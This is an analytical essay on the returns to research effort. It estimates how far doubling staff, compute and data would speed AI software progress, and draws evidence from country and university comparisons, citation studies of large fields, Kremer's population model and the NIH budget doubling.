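Differences between small and large models suggest that part of what looks like better software depends on having more compute. To test this, Josephson's team at the University of Chicago trained a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of full size, with and without various improvements (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Combining three techniques that developers use in models of every size reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Another technique, multi-query attention, saves memory in large models but gave no training benefit at this size.

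The team did not test the largest improvements. Josephson estimates from earlier research that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, increased efficiency 10- to 50-fold at large scale. He suggests that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency. That figure depends mostly on the transformer and its derivatives, and improvements were classified partly by which models happened to use them.

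Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now match the size of the largest models. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

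capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which further improvements are useless without more compute. But they also offer a different explanation for the evidence. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that suited large computers. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more improvements for small ones.

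When all inputs double, training compute doubles too, so new algorithms are no more likely to lack the compute they need. Even if some of the measured gains come from growth in compute rather than from research, the time lead changes little. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles every seven months. Doubling compute would therefore bring forward any gains that depend on it by about seven months.

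### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (searching for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions), and linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints). They measured research input by the number of people who had published papers on each.

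| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r (90% interval) | Time for the number of authors to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 18 months |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 8 years |
| Linear programming | 6 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 10 years |

The last column, calculated from their data, is efficiency's doubling time multiplied by the simple ratio of growth rates. If the number of authors is a good measure of research input, it is also the final time lead from a full doubling. Computer vision and linear programming have similar values of r, but a full doubling would put computer vision about a year ahead and linear programming nearly ten. Linear programming is an old field with slowly growing research, so it resembles the chip industry more than it does the rest of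 AI.

The number of authors leaves out compute, which also grew, so the true leads are probably shorter than those in the table. The figures for progress are also rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues took a finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it upwards. Improvements made after pretraining multiply the gains from pretraining, which might double r. Software progress also gives models new abilities, besides reducing the compute needed for existing ones, and this might double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

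Forethought's estimate differs from others partly because it uses a different unit of progress. Forethought counts software as having doubled when the gain in AI systems' mental work equals the gain from running twice as many copies. As with transistors, changing the unit changes r but not the time lead.

Eth and Davidson reduce their range to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Researchers would then run fewer experiments than they would with growing compute, and they would miss the easy discoveries available to the first people who design algorithms for a new scale. On the other hand, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. The lower range does not apply to a full doubling, because compute doubles at the start and then continues to grow.

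Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research input as an average of the growth rates of staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that help with research, weighted by each input's share of spending. This works if laboratories spend their money well. A laboratory that got more progress from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of wages would move money from wages to compute until both dollars produced the same progress. At that point, if compute takes 60% of the budget, 1% more compute raises research input by 0.6%.

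The laboratories do not publish the shares, but Cunningham and colleagues can largely do without them because the main inputs have grown at similar rates. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and AI chips about 3.3-fold. Taking research input and algorithmic efficiency both to have tripled each year gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The value of r depends heavily on the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. With the same growth in inputs, a tenfold gain per year would make r about 2.1, and the 1.5-fold gain for small models would make it about 0.4. But all three values of r give the same time lead of 7.6 months, which is how long inputs that triple every year take to double.

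### How much of the progress comes from compute

Laboratories use compute for experiments as well as for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. It is much harder to say how far progress would have slowed without the compute for experiments.

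In early 2025, AI forecasters debated a calculation of whether machine-learning research speeds up in proportion to its inputs. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew 3- to 4-fold a year, research hardware 4-fold, and the number of researchers 3-fold. It counted the growth in researchers as 2-fold because their average quality was falling. It also used a guess, based partly on poll questions, that having a tenth of the compute would slow researchers by a factor of 2.5 once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour.

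The author asked whether AI researchers could make software improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. This is possible only if doubling labour alone more than doubles progress. The author reduced the 2-fold growth in labour to 1.6-fold, or 2^0.7, because working in parallel is difficult. Research input then grew 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency by 2.3 gave 1.52, and multiplying this by 2^0.6 gave 2.3. Because 2.3 is more than 2, the author concluded that progress could accelerate.

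A reply pointed out that this method depends on the unit of time. Over six months instead of a year, the same growth rates give 1.87, which is less than 2 and reverses the conclusion. The ratio of the two growth rates doesn't depend on the unit of time. It gives an r of about 1.5, and multiplying by labour's exponent gives 0.9, slightly too low for acceleration. The author accepted the correction. But the same discussion suggested that a doubling of training efficiency might count as about two doublings of AI labour, because it also makes the models more capable, and this would bring the figure back above 1.

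When all inputs are doubled, the allowance for parallel work belongs in λ rather than in the measure of research input. Measured without this allowance, research input grew about 2.6-fold a year, r is about 1.3, and the figure for labour alone is about 0.8.

The exponents are uncertain as well. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the exponent on compute at only 0.20, because American research and development organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. With this exponent, doubling compute every two years would double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew. But their figure covers all kinds of research organisations, most of which use far less compute than an AI laboratory. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which suggests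 an exponent nearer 0.6.

The next table compares the three exponents, using the growth rates from early 2025 and assuming that λ is 0.7. The third column gives the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when labour alone doubles. If that number is above 1, AI researchers could keep software progress accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

| Exponent on compute | Speed-up from doubling labour alone | Efficiency doublings per doubling of labour | Speed-up from a full doubling | Time lead from a full doubling |
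| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.2 | 1.62 | 10 months |
| 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 7 months |

Whether AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep accelerating progress depends largely on the exponent. In a full doubling, labour and compute double together, so the exponent does not affect the first-day speed-up, and it changes the time lead by less than three months.

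### Whether researchers can replace compute

These exponents also rest on the assumption that more labour can always make up for less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to test this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so how these companies changed their mix of staff and chips should indicate how easily one can replace the other.

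The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute depended on how compute was counted. With total research compute as the input, it was about 2.6, which means the two are good substitutes. But as AI models grow, realistic experiments need more compute. When the input was instead the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the economic model used, but the estimate is within the margin of error of 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

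Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, though the data are weak. For example, they assumed that every company had, in every year, the same ratio of research compute to training compute as OpenAI had in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Doubling both researchers and experiments doubles research input with either elasticity, but doubling compute does not always double the number of experiments. If the doubled world has twice as many laboratories training models of the same size as before, the number of large experiments doubles. If the existing laboratories instead use their extra chips to double the size of their largest training runs, each large experiment uses twice as much compute and the number of large experiments stays the same. With an elasticity of 0, the additional researchers would then have no additional experiments to work on, and the first-day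 speed-up in algorithmic efficiency would be 1, although the models would still improve because their training runs would be larger.

### Twice the data

In most fields, more data helps mainly by giving researchers more to learn from, but in machine learning it also goes directly into the product. Under the scaling law, if q were 0.3, doubling the training text would reduce the last term by 19% and leave the other two unchanged. This would improve a model substantially if it were held back mainly by a shortage of text, but only slightly if it were held back mainly by its size.

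Training a model of the same size on twice the text takes twice the compute, and doubling all inputs would provide both. The resulting improvement would come only once, when the next training run finished.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this is equivalent to compute growing 12- to 15-fold a year. Doubling the compute in a training run, with enough data to use it, is therefore equivalent to only about three months of progress in the models.

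Doubling the supply of training text does not necessarily change how fast the software improves. A laboratory with twice the text and the same algorithms trains a better model, but it has not found a way to train one with less compute. Choosing good data is part of the software, however, so there are exceptions. A developer who needs no more text than before could keep only the better half of the doubled supply, and the model might then reach its old performance with less compute. That would count as a one-time gain in algorithmic efficiency.

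More data could have a larger effect if Beren Millidge is right that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", a claim that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He means better filtering of text and the expensive data that laboratories create for the later stages of training. If so, an estimate that omits data overstates the effect of researchers and chips, because some of that apparent effect comes from spending on data. The time lead would then depend partly on how fast data has grown, but there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it.

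### The time lead

The lead can be calculated from several sets of growth rates. In the two rows with 3.3-fold growth in chips, labour has a weight of one third, based on an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

| Growth rates per year | Growth in research input per year | Final time lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff 1.6-fold, compute 4-fold (early 2025, with the allowance for parallel work) | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
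| Staff 2-fold, compute 4-fold (early 2025, without it) | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Staff 2-fold, chips 3.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| All inputs 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Staff 3-fold, chips 3.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 7 months |

The leads are similar because each is an average of the doubling times of staff and compute. If staff doubles every twelve months and compute every seven, any weighting gives a lead between seven and twelve months. A broader measure of staff might give a longer lead, since the leading laboratories grew from almost nothing, as Intel did in the 1970s. But in computer vision, the number of authors took 13 months to double, so even a measure that covers a whole field gives a lead of only about a year.

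The next table shows how the lead grows if inputs triple every year. It uses the two values of λ that forecasters commonly assume, the lower of which is also close to the estimate for the chess program Stockfish. Language models have no good direct estimate.

| Time after the doubling | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Time lead if λ = 0.7 | Speed-up if λ = 0.4 | Time lead if λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
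| 0 | 1.62 | 0 months | 1.32 | 0 months |
| 6 months | 1.35 | 2.8 months | 1.24 | 1.7 months |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 4.5 months | 1.18 | 2.9 months |
| 2 years | 1.09 | 6.2 months | 1.11 | 4.7 months |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 7.6 months | 1.00 | 7.6 months |

The first-day speed-up would be about as large as in any other field with the same λ, but it would fade within a few years instead of a few decades. With λ = 0.7, it would fall to 1.46 after three months, about as long as a large training run takes.

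The lasting gain in efficiency is less certain than the lead. If efficiency triples every year, a lead of 7.6 months makes software twice as efficient as it would otherwise be. The gain is about fourfold if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and about 30% if it grows 1.5-fold a year. For transistors, the gain is more than thirtyfold, mainly because the lead is much longer.

Inputs may now be growing faster than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such systems accounted for 5% of research spending (an invented figure), this growth would shorten the lead to about five months. Such growth cannot last, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

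Better AI models also speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that progress could keep accelerating without any growth in other inputs if each additional point on the index raised research effort by more than 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. This is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

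Doubling training compute would add about 4.5 points to the index. At 9% per point, research effort would rise by at most about 48% once researchers used the better models, on top of the original doubling. This would increase both the speed-up and the lasting gain in efficiency. But as long as the effect stays below the threshold, the final lead would still equal the time inputs normally take to double, because AI would help in the same way on the old path. Above the threshold, progress would accelerate even with constant inputs, and past growth in inputs would no longer determine the lead.

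Growth in inputs could also slow. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power and capital may limit compute, and that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If research inputs grew by only 30% a year, doubling them all would eventually put software more than two and a half years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

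## Comparisons of countries, universities and fields

The history of a single technology provides little information about λ, because research effort and difficulty usually rise together. Comparing countries at the same moment is one way to avoid this problem. Suppose one country has twice as many researchers and laboratories as another and an economy twice as large. If scientists in both read the same journals, they start from roughly the same existing knowledge, as in a full doubling. If the larger country then makes 1.6 times as many discoveries, λ is about 0.68.

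Countries that differ in the size of their research systems usually differ in other ways too. Large research systems are often richer and attract talented people from small ones, which makes scale look more productive than it is. Discoveries also cross borders. Phones improve as fast in Luxembourg as in the United States, so a comparison of how fast technology advances in each country would find almost no effect of size, even if the size of the world's research effort mattered a great deal. Economists therefore compare what each country's own researchers produce, mostly papers and patents. These counts can overstate the world's progress, because when teams in two countries publish the same result, each country gets credit for the same discovery.

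### Countries and universities

AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016, updated 2017) collects eight studies of how research output changes with size.

| What the study compared | Outputs | Returns to scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, all research and development | Research | Increasing in more than two thirds of them |
| Countries, economics | Research | Increasing in all except the United States |
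| Dutch universities, economics and business | Research | Increasing, constant or decreasing, depending on specialisation |
| British universities, economics | Research | Constant overall |
| Australian universities | Research and teaching | Constant in most |
| English universities | Research and teaching | Close to constant in most |
| American universities | Research and teaching | Decreasing on average |
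| Departments of a Taiwanese university | Research and teaching | Increasing in the five departments furthest from the best size |

AI Impacts suggests that large universities may suffer from bureaucracy that does not affect a country's research as a whole. A doubled world could avoid this problem by having twice as many universities of today's size. The country-level results are therefore closer to the thought experiment, but there are only two of them, and other work conflicts with them. Michael Obersteiner, of the Institute for Advanced Studies, found signs of decreasing returns in academic research in 17 OECD countries between 1989 and 1996.

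Most of the eight studies use data envelopment analysis, which compares each university or country with the best performers in the sample. For example, four hypothetical universities might have researchers as their only input and papers as their only output.

| University | Researchers | Papers | Output compared with the best at any size | Output compared with the best at its own size | Scale efficiency |
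| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 200 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 400 | 500 | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| D | 300 | 320 | 71% | 80% | 89% |

1. Find the university with the most papers per researcher. This is B, with 1.5. At that rate A would publish 150 papers, so its 100 papers are 67% of the best.
2. Find the best output at each university's own size, using real universities or averages of them. Halfway between B and C is an imaginary university with 300 researchers and 400 papers, so D's 320 papers are 80% of the best.
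3. Divide the first percentage by the second. The result, scale efficiency, is the part of the shortfall that the method blames on size.
4. See whether the university is smaller or larger than the best size. A is too small, so it has increasing returns, while C and D are too large and have decreasing returns.

With several inputs and outputs, a computer also searches for the weights that make each university look as good as possible.

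The method attributes the whole gap between A and B to size, although B may simply have better researchers. A single error in B's figures would change the results for all the others. The method also finds at least one unit of the best size in every sample, whether or not a best size exists. It may therefore have produced the exception in economics, where every country but the United States shows increasing returns. If that exception is real, it matters more than the other countries' results, because a doubling of world research starts from a larger scale than any country's. None of the eight studies provides a value for λ, because the method's estimates of the strength of returns cannot be compared between samples.

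### What papers and patents measure

Researchers have to publish to keep their jobs, so doubling their number might double the number of papers even if the added researchers discovered nothing. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), a study of regional research, found that publications per researcher rise roughly as the square root of spending per researcher, so doubling that spending would produce about 41% more papers per researcher. But regions that published more per researcher tended to place a smaller share of their papers in top-ranked journals.

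*Scale, Efficiency, and the Geography of Knowledge Production* finds that a country's accumulated knowledge strongly predicts how many articles its scientists publish, but has no detectable effect on its share of the most-cited 1% of papers.

Patents depend on law and subsidies as well as invention. The appendix to that paper cites Hu and Jefferson's finding that policy incentives drove much of a nearly tenfold rise in Chinese patent filings between 1995 and 2005. Some economists use patents to measure research effort instead of its results. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can then make effort appear to jump while progress stays the same, which pushes the estimate of λ towards zero.

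### Estimates of λ across studies

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of how strongly new knowledge responds to research inputs. Their average exponent was about 0.2. If λ had that value when all inputs were doubled, progress would speed up by only 15%, and doubling the pace would take 32 times the inputs. They also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals prefer certain results.

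The average estimate of λ is higher when economists measure research by labour rather than spending, perhaps because a rise in spending can consist partly of higher pay. It is also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in research effort that have an outside cause. Random errors in measuring research effort bias ordinary estimates towards zero, and a good instrument corrects for this. Both differences suggest that the true λ is above 0.2. But the average is lower in samples of rich countries, which do most of the world's frontier research.

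*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* lists a smaller set of estimates. The table below groups most of them and adds the speed-up each exponent implies.

| Data | Exponent on research labour | Speed-up from doubling it | Exponent on existing knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American patents, six sets of estimates | 0.12–0.56 | 1.09–1.47 | Not given |
| United States and Germany | 0.10–0.48 | 1.07–1.39 | 0.10–0.83 |
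| OECD countries, three sets of estimates | 0.20–0.85 | 1.15–1.80 | 0.02–1.19 |

The paper's illustrations use an exponent of 0.4 on labour, which gives a speed-up of 1.32. If these studies compared places with different numbers of researchers but the same equipment, dividing 0.4 by the labour share of 0.6 used earlier gives a λ of about 0.67 and a speed-up of 1.59 from a full doubling. But places with more researchers usually have more equipment too, so the 0.4 probably already includes part of the equipment's effect.

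Some of the American estimates come from individual firms, which can bias them upwards. A firm that doubles its research while its rivals do not may patent inventions that the rivals would have made a year later, in which case the firm's output rises by more than the world's.

### How a low λ can coexist with increasing returns

Exponents well below 1 seem to contradict the increasing returns that some studies find across countries. Much of the difference comes from how they treat existing knowledge. Many of these studies use a formula like

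new ideas per year = c × S^λ × K^φ

where c is a constant, S is research input, K is the stock of ideas that the country has already produced, and φ is 1 − β in the earlier notation. A country twice as large typically has twice the research input and twice the stock. Its output of new ideas is then 2^(λ+φ) times as large. With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.9, that is 2.46 times, so returns are increasing. In a full doubling, existing knowledge stays as it is, and the same exponents give only 2^0.4, or 1.32.

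*Evolution of Regional Innovation with Spatial Knowledge Spillovers* (2018) reports increasing returns for Chinese regions. The exponents on research capital, research staff, local knowledge and knowledge from other regions add up to more than 1, so doubling all four would more than double research output. Local knowledge plays the largest part. Doubling only staff and capital would raise output by less.

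The figure of 1.32 may still be too low. Economists usually measure K by counting a country's past patents or papers. A country with many past patents also has experienced engineers, good universities and firms that know how to turn an idea into a product. A full doubling would double all of these, so part of the effect attributed to K belongs with S. It is hard to say how large that part is.

Some estimates of φ are large. A 2006 paper by Abdih and Joutz, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* also lists, puts φ at 1.44. Taken literally, this means a constant number of researchers would produce ever faster percentage growth, which does not fit how growth behaved in the twentieth century. In *Scale, Efficiency, and the Geography of Knowledge Production*, φ averages 0.76 across countries but is 3.23 for Türkiye and small or negative for the United States and Japan.

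Catching up explains this pattern fairly well. A country building up its research can absorb discoveries made elsewhere, so its output grows quickly for a while. Mosahid Khan, of the World Intellectual Property Organization, and a co-author found increasing returns to the knowledge stock in 31 emerging countries, but they describe these countries as in transition and think their growth may slow. *An empirical contribution to knowledge production and economic growth*, which covers 19 OECD countries, finds that accumulating knowledge raises TFP considerably where the domestic stock is small and only modestly where it is already large. It also finds ample evidence of duplicated research. Because the world as a whole can't grow by catching up, frontier countries are the better guide to what would happen if all research inputs doubled.

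### Populations that exchanged no ideas

Countries today share most of their knowledge, but the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa shared none after rising seas separated them at the end of the last ice age. Michael Kremer used this separation as a natural experiment in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model assumes that before modern times, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer, so population density can stand in for the level of technology.

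Kremer's figures give the Old World roughly 5 people per square kilometre by about 1500, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and so probably by the number of people each could support at the start. Tasmania had simpler tools than any of these regions, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

These differences built up over about ten thousand years, so they are better evidence of the lasting gain from a larger population than of λ. They also include a feedback that the thought experiment leaves out. Better farming feeds more people, who have more ideas, so inputs do not stay at a fixed multiple of their old path.

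The population figures are also uncertain. Kremer's density for the Americas assumes 14 million inhabitants, but Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492. With their figure, the Old World was about three times as densely populated as the Americas, not thirteen times. The regions also differed in geography as well as size, which partly explains their densities. Eurasia had more animals and plants suitable for farming, and much of Australia is desert.

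Kremer's other test used estimates of world population going back a million years. Until about the 1960s, the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. We would expect this pattern if more people meant more inventors and each doubling of inputs doubled the speed of research.

Taken literally, the trend even implies a λ of 1 or more. If land earns a third of output, the population that a technology can feed rises with the cube of A, so A rises with the cube root of population. Each doubling of population then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(λ − β/3). To match the trend, this factor must equal 2, which requires a λ of 1 if β is zero, or 1.8 if β is 2.4, the value for the modern economy. But research input probably grew faster than population, because writing, cities, printing and long-distance trade let a larger share of people invent things and learn from each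 other. If research input rose with the square of population, a λ of 0.5 would be enough with β at zero.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has argued that the early population figures economists use are largely guesses. Much of the world had no census until recent centuries, and filling the gaps with a smooth curve may create the pattern that Kremer tested. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because where technology limits population, any improvement in farming raises the number of people, whether or not a larger population produced it.

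### Large scientific fields

Fields of science differ in size far more than most countries' research systems do, and the same field can grow tenfold within a few decades. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, asked whether important new work still gains recognition when a field becomes large. They analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 fields between 1960 and 2014, measuring a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

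The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans correlated each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The predicted correlation is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7% and just over 20%.

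They offer two explanations. Readers and reviewers with too much to read judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, so few spread across the whole field before newer ones arrive.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption score. A paper scores above zero if the later papers that cite it mostly do not cite the work it built on, which suggests it has replaced that work. The share of papers scoring above zero falls steeply as fields grow, but their number does not. The table gives the shares Chu and Evans predicted and the number of papers each implies.

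| Papers per year | Share scoring above zero | Number scoring above zero | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

"Highly disruptive" papers are those with disruption scores in the top 5% of all papers. In fields that publish between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, each doubling of output is associated with about 1.53 times as many highly disruptive papers, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers a year, the multiple is only 1.17, and λ is about 0.2. Across the whole range, each doubling is associated with 1.6 to 1.7 times as many papers that score above zero. If highly disruptive papers are a fair measure of progress, doubling a field still speeds it up, but by much less once the field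 is very large.

Older fields also tend to be larger, so age may explain some of this. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans estimate that ten times as many papers raise the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, after adjusting for the calendar year and lasting differences between fields. The simple comparison gives about 0.25. On the smaller estimate, doubling the number of papers raises the correlation by less than 0.03, about as much as four or five years of ageing. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

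A field can keep advancing while its most-cited papers stay the same. A 1976 paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans agree that hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. Engineers can also improve a technology for decades without replacing its founding papers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling while citations in electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in their data, became more concentrated.

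The effect of doubling a field also depends on whether the field splits. If a field with 50,000 papers a year grows to 100,000, its members compete for places in the same canon. If it splits into two specialities with 50,000 papers each, competition within each does not increase, and the number of disruptive papers could double, provided the two specialities do not repeat each other's work. Chu and Evans doubt that fields split so easily, because reading lists, courses and promotions follow the established boundaries.

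## What happened when research funding or demand rose suddenly

A sudden increase in research funding whose cause lies outside research is better evidence than a comparison of countries or fields, which cannot fully show whether a large research system causes more discoveries or grows where discoveries are easy to make. For example, American research budgets rose steeply because of the Cold War after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. If technology then improves faster in the areas that got the money, the money is the most likely reason. Wartime orders similarly helped economists separate the effect of experience on factory costs from the effect of time.

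A jump in funding should also help separate λ from β, but results often take five to fifteen years to appear, and by then much else has changed. These episodes therefore provide better evidence about the lasting gain than about the first-day speed-up.

Sudden increases in funding or demand also fall well short of doubling every input. A government can double a budget in five years, but training a scientist takes longer than that, and the number of patients, instrument makers and customers stays much the same. These shortages make the effect of extra money smaller than that of a full doubling. Other differences increase the effect, such as a favoured field's ability to hire researchers away from neighbouring fields, which is impossible when every field doubles.

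### The NIH doubling

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic research in biology, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the increase at 76% when adjusted for consumer prices and 66% when adjusted for the prices of biomedical research, which rose faster.

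Some of this growth would have happened anyway. NIH funding had grown by 40% in real terms over the previous decade, or about 3.4% a year. At that rate it would have risen by 18% between 1998 and 2003, so the "doubling" left the 2003 budget only about 49% above its earlier trend.

The table follows the standard NIH grant, which pays for a scientist and a small team. It covers applications for new projects.

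| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |
| Applications per grant awarded | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new grants rose by 30% and their average value by 59%, before adjusting for inflation. Larger grants can buy more research, since they pay for equipment and junior staff. But the number of scientists grew much more slowly than the money. The number of applicants for these grants rose by 17% between 1998 and 2003. Over the doubling period, the number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13% and that of biology postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) by 18%.

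Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. A scientist who moves from Seoul to Boston adds to American research but not to the number of scientists in the world. Any gain in American output is therefore larger than the gain worldwide.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that scientific output rose, although most scientists believed it had. They cite Sachs's 2007 finding that biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. The share of American science articles in biology and medicine also did not rise between 1995 and 2005, even though these fields' share of the basic research budget grew. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant increased publications only slightly, and more for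 younger scientists than older ones.

Later assessments are no more favorable. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the doubling did not appear to produce "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research". Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2023) calls its effects mixed at best and notes that annual budgets put pressure on the NIH to spend the money quickly.

This is weak evidence for a low λ, because research inputs did not rise enough to produce a large effect. Suppose the number of researchers grew by a sixth and everything else they used grew by 66%. With a labour share of 0.6, total research input would have risen by about 34%. If λ is 0.75, research would have been 25% faster by the end of the five years, compared with 68% faster if all inputs had doubled. Even that 25% gain would have been hard to see by 2005, because it would have built up gradually, much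 of it would have arrived late, and the publication counts include work that the NIH did not fund. Jacob and Lefgren's comparison may also understate what research money achieves, because applicants who narrowly missed a grant could find money elsewhere.

### When the growth stopped

Before inflation, the NIH budget grew by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007. By 2007, spending had fallen 6.6% from its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, or 10.9% after adjusting for biomedical prices. As the table shows, scientists responded by submitting more applications even as the number of new grants fell. Some applied several times because they needed money to keep their laboratories open, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals. The success rate for first attempts fell from 17% in 2003 to 8% in 2006.

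Freeman and Van Reenen use a model to explain why a short burst of spending causes such trouble. In the model, the number of scientists in a given year is the number who stayed from the year before plus the number of newcomers. A field with 1,000 scientists, 5% of whom leave each year, needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,200 scientists within a year, it needs 250. The following year it needs only 60, and many of the people who trained during the boom cannot find jobs in the field. If the field instead takes five years to reach 1,200, it needs between 90 and 98 newcomers a year while it grows and 60 a year afterward.

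Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than the size of the change. If it rises with the square of the change, hiring 200 extra people at once causes five times as much disruption as hiring 40 a year for five years. In a full doubling, the extra laboratories already exist and have experienced staff. The NIH's adjustment problems are therefore another reason to expect more from a full doubling than from a doubled budget.

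The surge was also too short for the lasting gain from higher funding to be measured. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a forecast that by 2009 real NIH spending would be 13.4% below its 2004 peak. Spending would then be only about 5% higher than if it had kept growing at the old 3.4% rate. The extra spending from 1999 to 2009 roughly adds up to a little under three years of funding on the old path. Even if research had advanced in proportion to funding, the surge would have put it less than three years ahead.

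### How much of the money went into higher pay

Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of trained scientists and engineers changes little in the short run when pay rises. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage surveys to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee found no such increase for civil, mining, industrial or chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, according to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*.

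Goolsbee concluded that, because of these pay rises, the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a policy estimated to raise research by 10% would really raise it by 6.7 to 7.7%.

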